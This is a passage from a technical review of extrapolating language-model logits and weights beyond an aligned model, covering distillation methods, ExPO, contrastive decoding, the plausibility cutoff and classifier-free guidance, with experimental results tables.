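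Other methods limit the log ratio itself. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) passes the contrast between a strong and a weak teacher through the tanh function, so each token's contribution stays between −1 and 1. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) compares one teacher's predictions with and without a condition in the question, and clips the difference before adding it to the teacher's scores. With a clip at c, extrapolation can multiply a token's weight by at most exp[(λ − 1) × c]. This prevents a single extreme ratio from dominating, but the total distance still varies from step to step.

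### Distillation on fixed text

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* also has a training method, which uses existing solutions instead of the student's own answers. The reference model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The aligned model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which gives more accurate answers in fewer tokens. Other developers had made it from the reference model with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the reference model toward the mixed logits for only 200 steps of 16 solutions each.

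| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | 0 |
| Student, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17.4 |
| Aligned model | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 33.9 |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37.5 |
| Student, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42.1 |
| Student, λ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 47.8 |
| Student, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 50.8 |

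Mild extrapolation matched or slightly beat the aligned model while using slightly fewer tokens. At λ = 10, the student used half as many tokens as the reference model, with similar or better accuracy.

The paper's headline figure, a saving of 54.6% without loss of performance, comes from two rounds of this procedure, both at λ = 2. In the second round, the student from the first replaced the aligned model. The resulting model scored 29.2%, 25.0% and 81.4%, roughly level with the reference model or above it, but below the aligned model on all three tests.

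In theory, repeating the process for three rounds at λ = 2 is equivalent to one round at λ = 8. But the student from the third round scored 14.6% on the 2024 AIME, about half the score from a single round at λ = 10. Each student differs slightly from its target, and the next round amplifies those differences along with the intended change.

### Why answers get longer

Extrapolation can lengthen answers even without the two errors discussed earlier as explanations, a length bias in the implicit reward and inflated scores for rare tokens. The specialized teachers wrote longer answers than the original Qwen3-4B, and extrapolation extends that change as it does any other. In the earlier example of two models that differ only in how often they stop, mixing at λ = 2 lengthened the average answer from 10 tokens to 82.

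Results from *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* support this simpler account. Its aligned model wrote shorter answers than the reference model, and the students' answers kept getting shorter as λ rose to 10. Extrapolation evidently has no general tendency to lengthen answers. If inflated rare tokens were the main cause, they would have to lengthen answers in one pair of models and shorten them in the other. This is an imperfect test of that explanation, because a short training run on fixed text gives rare tokens little chance to spread.

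The answer lengths in the D²-OPD experiments are mixed evidence for the rare-token explanation. ExOPD's answers were generally much longer than D²-OPD's, as it predicts. But another extrapolating method with no cap at each step also produced short answers, and a method that doesn't extrapolate produced long ones.

Ordinary distillation can make answers too long even without extrapolation. In one of Fang, Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the average answer grew from about 1,700 tokens to 4,730 with ordinary distillation and 5,250 with ExOPD, so extrapolation added only a small part of the growth. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which answers suddenly lengthen and fill with repetition, and attributes this to an objective that implicitly favors such text. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports the same symptoms alongside modest gains in accuracy, and proposes masking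 special tokens and penalizing distance from the starting student. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some cases to a teacher and student that end their answers with different tokens, so that training penalizes the student for stopping. A λ above 1 could also enlarge that disagreement.

Longer answers can then lead to still longer ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the teacher's feedback gets worse further into an answer. Training was stable with moderate length limits, but limits of 10,000 and 15,000 tokens led to a late collapse that began at the later tokens.

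The teacher's own change in length is the best-supported reason for the direction of the trend, though the two proposed explanations may also contribute. Repeating the ExOPD sweep with targets restricted to the teacher's most likely tokens would help separate them, because any remaining growth couldn't come from rare tokens.

### Whether training smooths out errors

A student may never learn the errors that direct sampling would reveal. The junk-token example shows why. At λ = 10, the extrapolated target gives the junk token 99.9% of the probability. Suppose a student starts as the reference model and trains toward that target with ExOPD. The expected push on a token's logit is

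student's probability of the token × (token's score − average score)

The junk token has the highest score, 23 against 2.9 for the good token. But the student samples it only once in a million draws, so training pushes it up about 100,000 times less strongly than the good token. In a short run, the student learns to produce the good token and barely learns to produce the junk one.

This protection depends on stopping early, because the push grows as the junk token becomes more likely. It also depends on the loss. With forward KL divergence, the push is the target's probability minus the student's, which is almost 1 for the junk token from the first step. A method like D²-OPD therefore needs a shortlist or a cap more than ExOPD does.

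Shared weights may also help. The student fits millions of positions with one set of parameters, so the teacher's errors tend to cancel out if they vary randomly between contexts. The student still learns errors that recur everywhere, such as a preference for a certain style or length.

Fang, Zhong and colleagues report an extreme case of training making an error worse. Their method rewards a 1.7B student for moving further from its base model, but only where a teacher favors the same direction, and the student scored 52.6%. Without the teacher, the student in effect kept extrapolating from itself, because each round amplified the changes from the round before. It ended up answering every test question with 5 to 13 tokens of repeated fragments, and all 10,560 answers were wrong.

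There is some indirect evidence of smoothing. The student trained at λ = 10 in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* still solved most MATH-500 problems, whereas the chat model that Liu and colleagues sampled directly at λ = 10 ran words together. But the models and tasks differed, and the student's evaluation used a low temperature and discarded the least likely tokens, which would hide much of the damage.

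*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) takes the opposite view. It studies a model that passes its input through the same layers several times, and it extrapolates from an early pass to the last one. It argues that distillation alone can at best match direct sampling from the extrapolated predictions, so it adds a reward for correct answers. That limit holds if the extrapolated teacher is the best available target, but the student could do better if it fails to learn some of the teacher's errors.

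The experiments with ExOPD, REOPD and D²-OPD compare students with the original teacher and with each other, but not with text sampled directly from the extrapolated teacher, so they don't show how students differ from that teacher. A fair test would use the same two models and the same λ for training the student and for sampling directly, and would sample from the full distribution so that rare tokens can appear.

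## Extrapolating model weights instead of scores

Developers can apply the same arithmetic to a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers from which it computes its logits. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, first posted in 2024, calls this method ExPO:

extrapolated weights = aligned weights + α × (aligned weights − reference weights)

This is the earlier formula with λ = 1 + α, applied to weights instead of logits. It produces one ordinary network, which avoids the extra compute needed to run two.

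### When weights and logits give the same result

Suppose the weights move along a straight line from the reference model (λ = 0) through the aligned model (λ = 1) and beyond. A token's logit then follows

logit at λ = r + λ × a + λ² × b + higher powers of λ

where r is the reference logit, a is the initial slope and b measures the curvature. If the higher powers are negligible, the aligned logit is r + a + b, and mixing the logits gives r + λ × (a + b). The two methods therefore differ by

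weight extrapolation − logit extrapolation = λ × (λ − 1) × b

If the logits change linearly with the weights, b is zero and the methods agree at every λ. Otherwise, the gap between them is at most b/4 for interpolation, but it reaches 2b at λ = 2 and 72b at λ = 9. Terms in higher powers of λ grow even faster.

Curvature arises because each layer feeds the next, so their changes multiply. If a toy network's logit is the product of two weights and tuning raises each weight from 1 to 1.1, the logit rises from 1 to 1.21. At λ = 2, extrapolating the weights gives a logit of 1.44, while extrapolating the logit directly gives 1.42. At λ = 9, the results are 3.61 and 2.89. The proof that links λ to retraining at β/λ concerns probabilities, so it covers weight extrapolation only while the two methods give similar results.

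ExPO relies on a first-order expansion of quality rather than of logits. If quality changes roughly linearly along the line from the reference model's weights to the aligned model's, and the aligned model is better, a model further along the line should be better still. Taken literally, this approximation predicts endless improvement, so it gives no stopping point. It also assumes that training stopped before the best point on the line, because quality would be flat there.

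In support, the researchers show that DPO changed the weights of one Zephyr model about 28 times less than supervised fine-tuning had. They also found that reward rose steadily as they interpolated from the reference model to the aligned one. But interpolation is a weak test, because curvature has much less effect between the two models than beyond λ = 1.

### Stopping early and extrapolating the rest

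The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from GPT-4. A full DPO run took 478 steps. The researchers also trained models for 10%, 20% and 40% of that length, extrapolated each one and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.

| Share of full run | Best α | λ | Raw win rate, before and after (%) | Length-adjusted win rate, before and after (%) |
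|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 5.9 → 17.9 | 10.4 → 16.3 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.6 → 22.7 | 12.9 → 21.3 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12.1 → 17.7 | 14.6 → 16.6 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 14.7 → 18.0 | 17.3 → 20.2 |

After extrapolation, the 20% model beat the fully trained one by 4 points. It took about 3 GPU-hours, including the search for α, compared with 12 for the full run. Longer answers explain part of the gain, since adjusting for length reduces it from 14 points to 8.

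The margin for error in choosing α can be small. For the 40% model, α = 0.5 was best, but α = 0.6 was worse than no extrapolation. Values much too large produced gibberish or answers that never ended.

Extrapolation did not reproduce the rest of the training run. If the weights had moved in a straight line at a constant speed, the 20% model would have matched the end of the full run at λ = 5. Instead, its reward at that setting was lower than without extrapolation, while the reward of the actual full run was higher. The weights must have changed direction or speed during training, so the best extrapolated model is not a forecast of a later checkpoint. Extrapolation may also help less after reinforcement learning, since ExPO did not improve the specialized Qwen3-4B teachers in *Learning beyond Teacher*.

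### How the researchers chose α

For each model, they tried several values of α on 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts and kept the one that gave the highest average score from a reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. This selection used neither AlpacaEval 2's prompts nor its judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may still share biases, such as scoring longer answers higher.

Most of the paper's other controlled tests are less independent because they use scores from the same reward model on the same 1,000 prompts. They can't show a loss, since the researchers kept only the best α and reported no result when even α = 0.1 failed to help. They also can't show whether the extrapolated model exploits flaws in that reward model.

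The sampling settings hide some kinds of degeneration. The models sampled from no more than the 40 most likely tokens, at a reduced temperature and with a penalty on repetition, so the results provide little evidence about rare junk tokens.

### Which training runs leave room to extrapolate

The researchers varied the 20% run to see what makes extrapolation work:

| Version of the 20% run | Reward before | Best α | Reward after | Answer length after (tokens) |
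|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.37 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| Two passes over the data | 4.93 | 0.3 | 5.06 | 362 |
| Three passes over the data | 4.47 | none helped | – | – |
| Learning rate doubled | 5.20 | 0.5 | 5.54 | 495 |
| Learning rate quadrupled | 5.33 | 0.4 | 5.52 | 434 |
| AdaGrad optimizer | 3.42 | 15.0 | 6.25 | 603 |
| RMSprop optimizer | 4.88 | 0.4 | 5.08 | 381 |
| Length-biased data | 5.05 | 0.4 | 5.11 | 875 |

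Changes that improved the trained model usually reduced the gain from extrapolation. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* suggests that longer training teaches the model superficial features, such as a preference for length, which worsen the direction of the weight change. To test this, the researchers trained first on the pairs in which the preferred answer was longer by the widest margin. Extrapolation then added almost nothing at 10% and 20% of the full run, and nothing at 40%.

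That test shows that biased data can spoil the direction, but length bias doesn't explain the other rows well. Among the other runs, the extrapolated models rank in the same order by reward as by answer length. The default run's answers nearly doubled, from 294 tokens to 567. Longer answers may account for some of the higher rewards, up to a point.

### Released models and failures

The researchers then applied ExPO to twelve released models, searching α from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1.

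| Model | Best α | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7b-alpha | 0.3 | 10.0 → 13.6 | 6.85 → 6.87 |
| Zephyr-7b-beta | 0.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 | 7.02 → 7.06 |
| Tulu-2 7B | 0.5 | 10.2 → 11.7 | 6.35 → 6.38 |
| Tulu-2 13B | 0.5 | 15.5 → 17.6 | 7.00 → 7.26 |
| Tulu-2 70B | 0.5 | 21.2 → 25.7 | 7.79 → 8.03 |
| Snorkel 7B | 0.3 | 24.0 → 26.4 | 7.63 → 7.69 |
| Llama-3 8B, iterative DPO | 0.3 | 36.0 → 37.8 | 8.08 → 8.45 |
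| Starling-7B-alpha | 0.2 | 18.3 → 19.5 | 7.82 → 7.91 |
| Starling-7B-beta | 0.5 | 25.8 → 26.4 | 8.10 → 8.18 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.5 | 4.0 → 4.3 | 5.17 → 5.26 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.5 | 18.3 → 22.7 | 7.72 → 7.80 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.5 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 8.13 → 8.26 |

Every model improved on both benchmarks, which is unlikely to be chance, but many of the gains are too small to trust individually. Eight of the MT-Bench gains are below 0.1. For seven models, the best α was the largest one tried, so a wider search might have found larger gains.

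In another test, ExPO raised the reward of 13 of 14 models trained with seven other preference-tuning methods. The exception was a Mistral model trained with KTO. Storm-7B, which had gone through three rounds of DPO, collapsed even at α = 0.1, possibly because it had already overfitted to its reward model. ExPO also usually amplified the side effects of tuning. For example, DPO had lowered the partially trained Zephyr models' scores on grade-school mathematics, and ExPO lowered them further.

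ExPO usually failed when the researchers extrapolated from a pretrained model past its supervised fine-tuned version. Some of the resulting models had trouble ending their answers or inserted special tokens by mistake. The researchers suggest that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights too much for a linear approximation to hold.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had more success with the same step in *Extrapolation Merging*. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on GPT-4-generated instructions, extrapolated two checkpoints of each with α up to 0.5, and merged the two results. Extrapolation alone raised the best average score by 2.8 points for Qwen2-7B and 2.2 for Qwen1.5-14B, but only 0.6 for Llama-3-8B and 0.2 for Mistral-Nemo. Merging added another 0.3 to 0.7 points.

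These gains are probably overstated, because Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoints, α and merging weights on the same benchmarks they report. Nearly all of Qwen2-7B's gain also came from grade-school mathematics, where its score rose from 41.6% to 58.3% while its other scores barely changed. In separate tests on individual benchmarks, performance rose and then fell as α increased if fine-tuning had helped, and fell throughout if fine-tuning had hurt.

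### Weights and logits compared on the same models

Liu and colleagues compared mixing weights with mixing logits in their MT-Bench sweep of Zephyr-7b-beta. Mixing weights worked, but less well. With logits, the score peaked near λ = 1, which is consistent with ExPO's small gain at α = 0.1 on the same model. MT-Bench scores depend heavily on the setup, though. The unmodified model scored 0.35 points higher in their tests than in ExPO's, a gap almost as large as ExPO's biggest gain.

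In *EpiCoDe*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that no method was consistently best. They fine-tuned four small models with supervised training on Chinese law, mathematics and logic questions, repeating each run with ten random seeds. They then extrapolated the change between the checkpoints after the first and second passes over the data, tuning the extrapolation strengths on separate validation questions. When mixing logits, they also used a plausibility cutoff. The table shows average accuracy across the three tasks.

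| Model | Fine-tuned (%) | Weights extrapolated (%) | Logits extrapolated (%) | EpiCoDe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 49.76 | 50.48 | 50.21 | 50.79 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.17 | 53.12 | 52.62 | 53.48 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.27 | 64.95 | 65.32 | 65.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.68 | 55.77 | 57.71 | 58.53 |

Extrapolating weights and extrapolating logits each did better in six of the twelve combinations of model and task. Extrapolating logits did much better on Llama, which had seen less Chinese text. The last column combines the methods by extrapolating the weights first, then extrapolating from the fine-tuned model's logits past those of the new model. This improved accuracy in 117 of 120 runs, compared with 102 for weights alone and 95 for logits alone.

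If logits changed linearly with weights, EpiCoDe would only take a longer step in the same direction, and a larger α would work just as well. Its advantage must come from something other than step length, such as a nonlinear relation between weights and logits, the cutoff, or an imperfect search for α.

Tao and colleagues argue that α, which they call μ, must be far below 1 because they estimate the change in loss from its slope at the fine-tuned model, and that estimate is accurate only near that model. The distance moved is α times the original weight change, so a limit on α alone doesn't ensure a small step. ExPO's best value of 8 can be consistent with their reasoning because the original weight change was small after a tenth of a DPO run.

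They also argue that nearby models make similar errors, which partly cancel when one model's logits are subtracted from the other's. Suppose a logit's typical error is 1 in the stronger model and 1.5 in the weaker one. At λ = 2, the combined error is 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 if the errors are perfectly correlated, but about 2.5 if they are independent. Consistent with this, subtracting the logits of the original model (before fine-tuning) often gave lower accuracy than using the fine-tuned model alone.

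### What carries over to logits

For small steps, the two calculations give nearly the same result, so ExPO's results are also relevant to logits. They suggest that many released models can gain a little from λ between 1.1 and 1.5, and that models whose training was stopped early can gain more.

The methods can fail for different reasons when the step is large. Mixing logits leaves both networks intact, so any new error comes from amplifying the differences between their outputs. Extrapolating weights creates a new network that no training run has corrected, and its internal calculations can break down before it produces any logits. The gibberish from a large α therefore doesn't show that mixing logits at the same λ would fail. ExPO's success at λ = 9 also doesn't show that mixing logits would be safe there, since the gap between the methods could be 72 times b or more.

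Developers can estimate b before they extrapolate weights instead of scores. They average the two models' weights, run the resulting network on some text, and subtract the average of the two models' logits from its logits. The difference is −b/4. At λ = 2, the difference between extrapolating weights and extrapolating logits should be about eight times as large and have the opposite sign, provided the higher powers of λ are still negligible.

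## Results from contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance

Researchers mixed logits with weights above 1 before anyone applied the formula to preference tuning. Since 2021 they have done this with a model and a deliberately bad copy, a large model and a small one, and a single model run with and without its prompt. None of these pairs has a retrained counterpart, so the results can't show whether extrapolation approximates retraining. But they provide a longer record of how text and images change as λ rises, and of what the plausibility cutoff can prevent.

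### Moving away from a toxic model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted GPT-2 Large to continue text without toxic language. They fine-tuned one copy on toxic web comments (the anti-expert) and another on non-toxic ones (the expert), then sampled from

base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

They also used the base model as its own expert. The formula then becomes (1 + α) × base − α × anti-expert, which is extrapolation at λ = 1 + α with the toxic anti-expert as the reference. At α = 2, or λ = 3, they sampled 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

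| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences, relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Base model against anti-expert | 19.1 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Expert against anti-expert | 12.8 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Extrapolating from the anti-expert alone removed most of the toxicity but doubled the perplexity and made the continuations less varied. This is probably because the anti-expert had learned the general style of web comments as well as their toxicity, and extrapolation pushed away from both. The expert had learned the same style, so subtracting the anti-expert from the expert mostly canceled it. Rare junk tokens can't explain the higher perplexity and reduced variety, because the sampler chose only from tokens to which the base model already gave high probability.

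Steering away from a bad model also doesn't guarantee movement toward a good one. With very negative prompts, steering away from a negative model made only 4.4% of continuations positive. Adding a positive expert, at a somewhat higher α, raised this to 36.4%.

### What the plausibility cutoff prevents

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) searched for text with the largest difference between a large model's log-probability and a small model's. This ranks tokens by their log ratio alone, as extrapolation does when λ is infinite. In one context where "1961" was a good continuation, the highest-scoring token was "NetMessage". Its probability was only 3 in a billion under the large model, but about 40,000 times lower under the small one.

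Li and colleagues introduced the plausibility cutoff to prevent this. It requires a token to have at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. The cutoff removes "NetMessage", and it would remove the junk token from the earlier example at every λ. It also protects obvious choices. After "unic", both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log ratio was almost zero and many bad tokens scored higher. When the top token's probability exceeds 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so only the top token remains. Ordinary extrapolation needs this second protection less, because a token's weight depends on its probability under the stronger model as well as on the ratio. At λ = 2, a token with probability 0.99 under both models keeps a weight of 0.99²/0.99 = 0.99.

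Li and colleagues contrasted GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small, both with and without the cutoff. Removing the cutoff lowered MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text, from 0.92 to 0.01 and raised perplexity from 18 to about 200,000. The diversity score, which measures how rarely phrases repeat, rose from 0.89 to a perfect 1.0 even though the text was gibberish.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant test, because its two models differ only by fine-tuning. It extrapolates beyond models fine-tuned on invented facts and scores, from 1 to 5, how many of those facts the outputs reveal.

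| λ | Gemma-3-1B, no cutoff | Gemma-3-1B, cutoff 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, no cutoff | Qwen3-32B, cutoff 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 4.31 | 3.82 | 3.53 | 1.87 |
| 11 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 1.24 |

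Without a cutoff, the small model peaked at λ = 1.5 and lost the whole gain by λ = 6. With a cutoff of 0.1, it still scored well at λ = 11. A cutoff of 0.5 was much too strict for the large model because it removed tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely, but not likely enough to pass. The score counts facts and doesn't measure fluency, so the text at λ = 11 may have read poorly despite its high score.

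*ONLY* (2025) also found that 0.1 was the best setting between 0 and 0.5 for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts one model's predictions under two opposite prompts, still uses the rule to exclude nonsensical tokens.

### What the cutoff leaves

The cutoff sets a minimum probability under the stronger model, but it doesn't limit the log ratio. Any token that passes a cutoff of 0.1 can overtake the most likely token if its log ratio is higher by 2.3/(λ − 1) nats. A probability ratio 10 times as large as the most likely token's is always enough at λ = 2, and 1.8 times as large is always enough at λ = 5.

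Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, use "obvious blindness" to describe how the method can pass over an obvious answer to which both models give a high probability. Their example is a question whose clearest answer is "bees". If both models give "bees" a probability of 0.6, but the large model gives "invertebrates" 0.1 and the small model gives it 0.005, then "invertebrates" passes the cutoff of 0.06. At λ = 2, it becomes more than three times as likely as "bees". A stricter cutoff would remove "invertebrates", but would also remove good alternatives elsewhere.

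One proposed method fits a curve to each token's probability across several model sizes, so that a probability that has leveled off stays level when extrapolated. It then fine-tunes the small model so that the usual subtraction in contrastive decoding reproduces these curves. On two datasets, this gave the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model a lower perplexity than the 12-billion-parameter version. Checkpoints saved during preference tuning could take the place of the intermediate model sizes, since they would show which probabilities were still changing when training stopped.

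The cutoff also does not prevent repetition, excessive length or errors caused by a flawed reward, since all of these can arise from tokens that are plausible under the stronger model.

### How much of the gain comes from the contrast

A cutoff changes sampling even at λ = 1, so researchers can attribute gains to extrapolation that the cutoff produced. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested this with three vision-language models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026). In one popular method, the weaker model is the same network given a noisy copy of the image, and λ is 2. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the image.

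| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Cutoff and contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Cutoff alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Always the most likely token | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding the contrast to the cutoff made the captions worse. The log ratio carried almost no information about whether an object was present, because the network could still recognize most objects in the noisy image. On yes-or-no questions, the contrast pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's false "yes" answers further toward "yes". *SHIELD* (2025) reports that varying the cutoff between 0.2 and 0.35 made little difference to hallucinations, so the cutoff's benefit may depend on the method and the range tested.

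For text, there is better evidence that the contrast itself helps. O'Brien and Lewis mostly chose the top-scoring token at every step, and a cutoff alone can't change that choice. With the contrast at λ = 1.5, their 65-billion-parameter model improved from 51.0% to 56.8% on grade-school mathematics. When they sampled instead, the contrast with its cutoff raised accuracy from 44.6% to 51.1%, about the same as choosing the most likely token without contrast. It also raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 20 sampled answers from 68.0% to 74.0%, and the cutoff alone gave no such benefit.

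### One model with and without its condition

Classifier-free guidance is the most widely used form of the calculation. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one image generator to work both with and without a class label by randomly hiding the label during training. At each denoising step they combine its two noise predictions as

(1 + w) × prediction with the label − w × prediction without it

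so λ = 1 + w. By 2026, the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) described guidance as a standard component of the best diffusion models.

The log ratio here compares an image's probability given its label with its probability without the label. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these probabilities is proportional to the probability of the label given the image, so raising λ favors images whose label is easy to guess. The formula appears to target the geometric mixture again, usually called the tilted distribution, with the distribution given the label in place of the aligned model.

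*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models by dropping the prompt from the second run. Extrapolation then favors text from which a reader could guess the prompt. At λ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and the three larger LLaMA models also got worse at trivia. O'Brien and Lewis found a similar decline on TriviaQA, from 72.2% to 69.9%, even though their weaker model was a smaller network that was given the whole prompt. A plausible reason is that both models in a pair have learned many of the facts, so the log ratio gives the correct answer little support.

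### Sweeps with a peak and a decline

O'Brien and Lewis varied λ for four sizes of LLaMA, always subtracting a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

| λ | 7B model (%) | 13B model (%) | 30B model (%) | 65B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| 1.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| 1.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

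The 65B model peaked earliest and fell furthest, ending below its score without extrapolation. Chang and colleagues prove that if logits change linearly with the logarithm of model size, contrastive decoding gives the logits of a larger hypothetical model, apart from a change in temperature. For the 65B pair, that model would have about 430 billion parameters at λ = 1.5 and 2.8 trillion at λ = 2. A real model of that size should do better than 44.6%, so the linear relationship can't hold that far.

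Sanchez and colleagues found a similar peak when they applied guidance to two chat models solving mathematics problems step by step. Small increases in λ raised both accuracy and the number of answers in a valid format. At larger values, accuracy fell even though the format stayed valid.

*Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measured fluency in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over many steps. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of w = 0.5, where w = 0 means no guidance. On the sentiment tasks it fell from 84 to 31. Perplexity rose again beyond about w = 1, and at w = 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum. The success rate on most tasks also declined at high w, because the text overshot its target. In vision-language models, *SHIELD* found that the share of captions with false objects was lowest at a contrast strength of 2.0, at 36.6%, compared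 with 41.6% at 1.0 and 38.4% at 2.5.

In *Flow Map Language Models* (2026), text models that mix logits broke down at λ of 10 and above, while a model that works with continuous representations stayed stable up to 100. The paper attributes the instability to the way discrete diffusion models choose several tokens at once as if they were independent. An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, so it doesn't have that particular problem.

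For images, the best guidance weight depends on the measure. The Inception Score rises when a classifier can label each image confidently. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between generated and real images gets worse if the generated ones lose variety. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of DiT-XL/2, an image generator whose FID improved from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at λ = 1.5. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results in which FID was best at small weights, while the Inception Score kept rising as the weight increased. This resembles overoptimization of a reward, because the Inception Score measures almost the same thing as the log ratio, which is how easily the label can be recognized.

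### Why strong guidance distorts

Guidance doesn't sample from the tilted distribution its formula suggests. In a diffusion model, it combines the two noisy distributions at each noise level, which is not the same as adding noise to the tilted distribution. Token-by-token mixing has a similar problem because it applies the formula at every step but omits the factor Z that accounts for later tokens.

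Pfrommer and colleagues derive an exact solution for a case that shows the size of the error. With the label, the data have two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Without it, the model's distribution has a single peak at 0. At λ = 2, the tilted distribution has its peaks at −6 and 6. By their formula, the median guided sample lies about 5.5 from zero, which is short of the tilted peaks but farther out than all but about 0.6% of the original samples.

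Their general result is that guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each cluster of images and concentrates samples around the image that the generator would produce from zero noise. This concentration has a limit, so samples keep some variety at any guidance strength. Tests on large image generators up to λ = 12 agreed with this. When a prompt produced two kinds of image about equally often, the kind that the theory predicted guidance would favor became more common as λ rose, but the other did not disappear. The tests used only an approximation of the zero-noise image, because starting from true zero noise often produced artifacts.

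An earlier proof by Chidambaram and colleagues, reviewed in *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), seems to predict the opposite, with samples piling up at the edge of their class. The two results make different assumptions about the model that isn't given the label. In the earlier proof, that model also covers a competing class, and guidance pushes samples away from that class. *Angle Domain Guidance* finds that this happens only to classes on the outside of the data. The earlier proof also shows that at large guidance weights, even a small error in the learned model can move samples far outside the real data. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) also finds that strong guidance pushes samples away from the boundary between classes.

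*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that guided samples deviate from the tilted distribution at every positive w. They stay close to the unguided distribution at w = 1 and resemble the limit of infinitely strong guidance at w = 15. The paper suggests that guidance improves FID despite this distortion because a little distortion may offset errors in the learned model, but it leaves a proof to later work.

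### Corrections that vary the strength

Several recent corrections replace the fixed weight. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) uses a formula for the guided distribution to choose the guidance strength at each denoising step. *SoftCFG* (2025) is designed for models that generate an image token by token, where strong guidance can also go too far. It adjusts the stored information about each earlier token according to how certain the model was of that token. *Angle Domain Guidance* rotates the image's internal representation instead of extrapolating it.

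The choice of weaker model can matter as much as the guidance strength. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) guided continuous diffusion language models away from their own early checkpoints. Checkpoints from a stage when the model still wrote very repetitive, predictable text worked best. Later checkpoints, which behaved more like the finished model, consistently led to too much guidance. The difference between the two models must point away from a real fault, so a weaker model that resembles the stronger one is not automatically safer. O'Brien and Lewis found that a partly trained small model worked better as the weaker model than a fully trained one, and that using a 7B model in that role harmed the 65B model's performance.

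### What applies to an aligned model

The best values of λ in these studies don't transfer to preference tuning, because the log ratios involved aren't a record of human preferences. The log ratio between a 65B model and a 1.5B model reflects everything the larger model learned better, and the log ratio between the same model with and without its prompt reflects what the prompt contributes.

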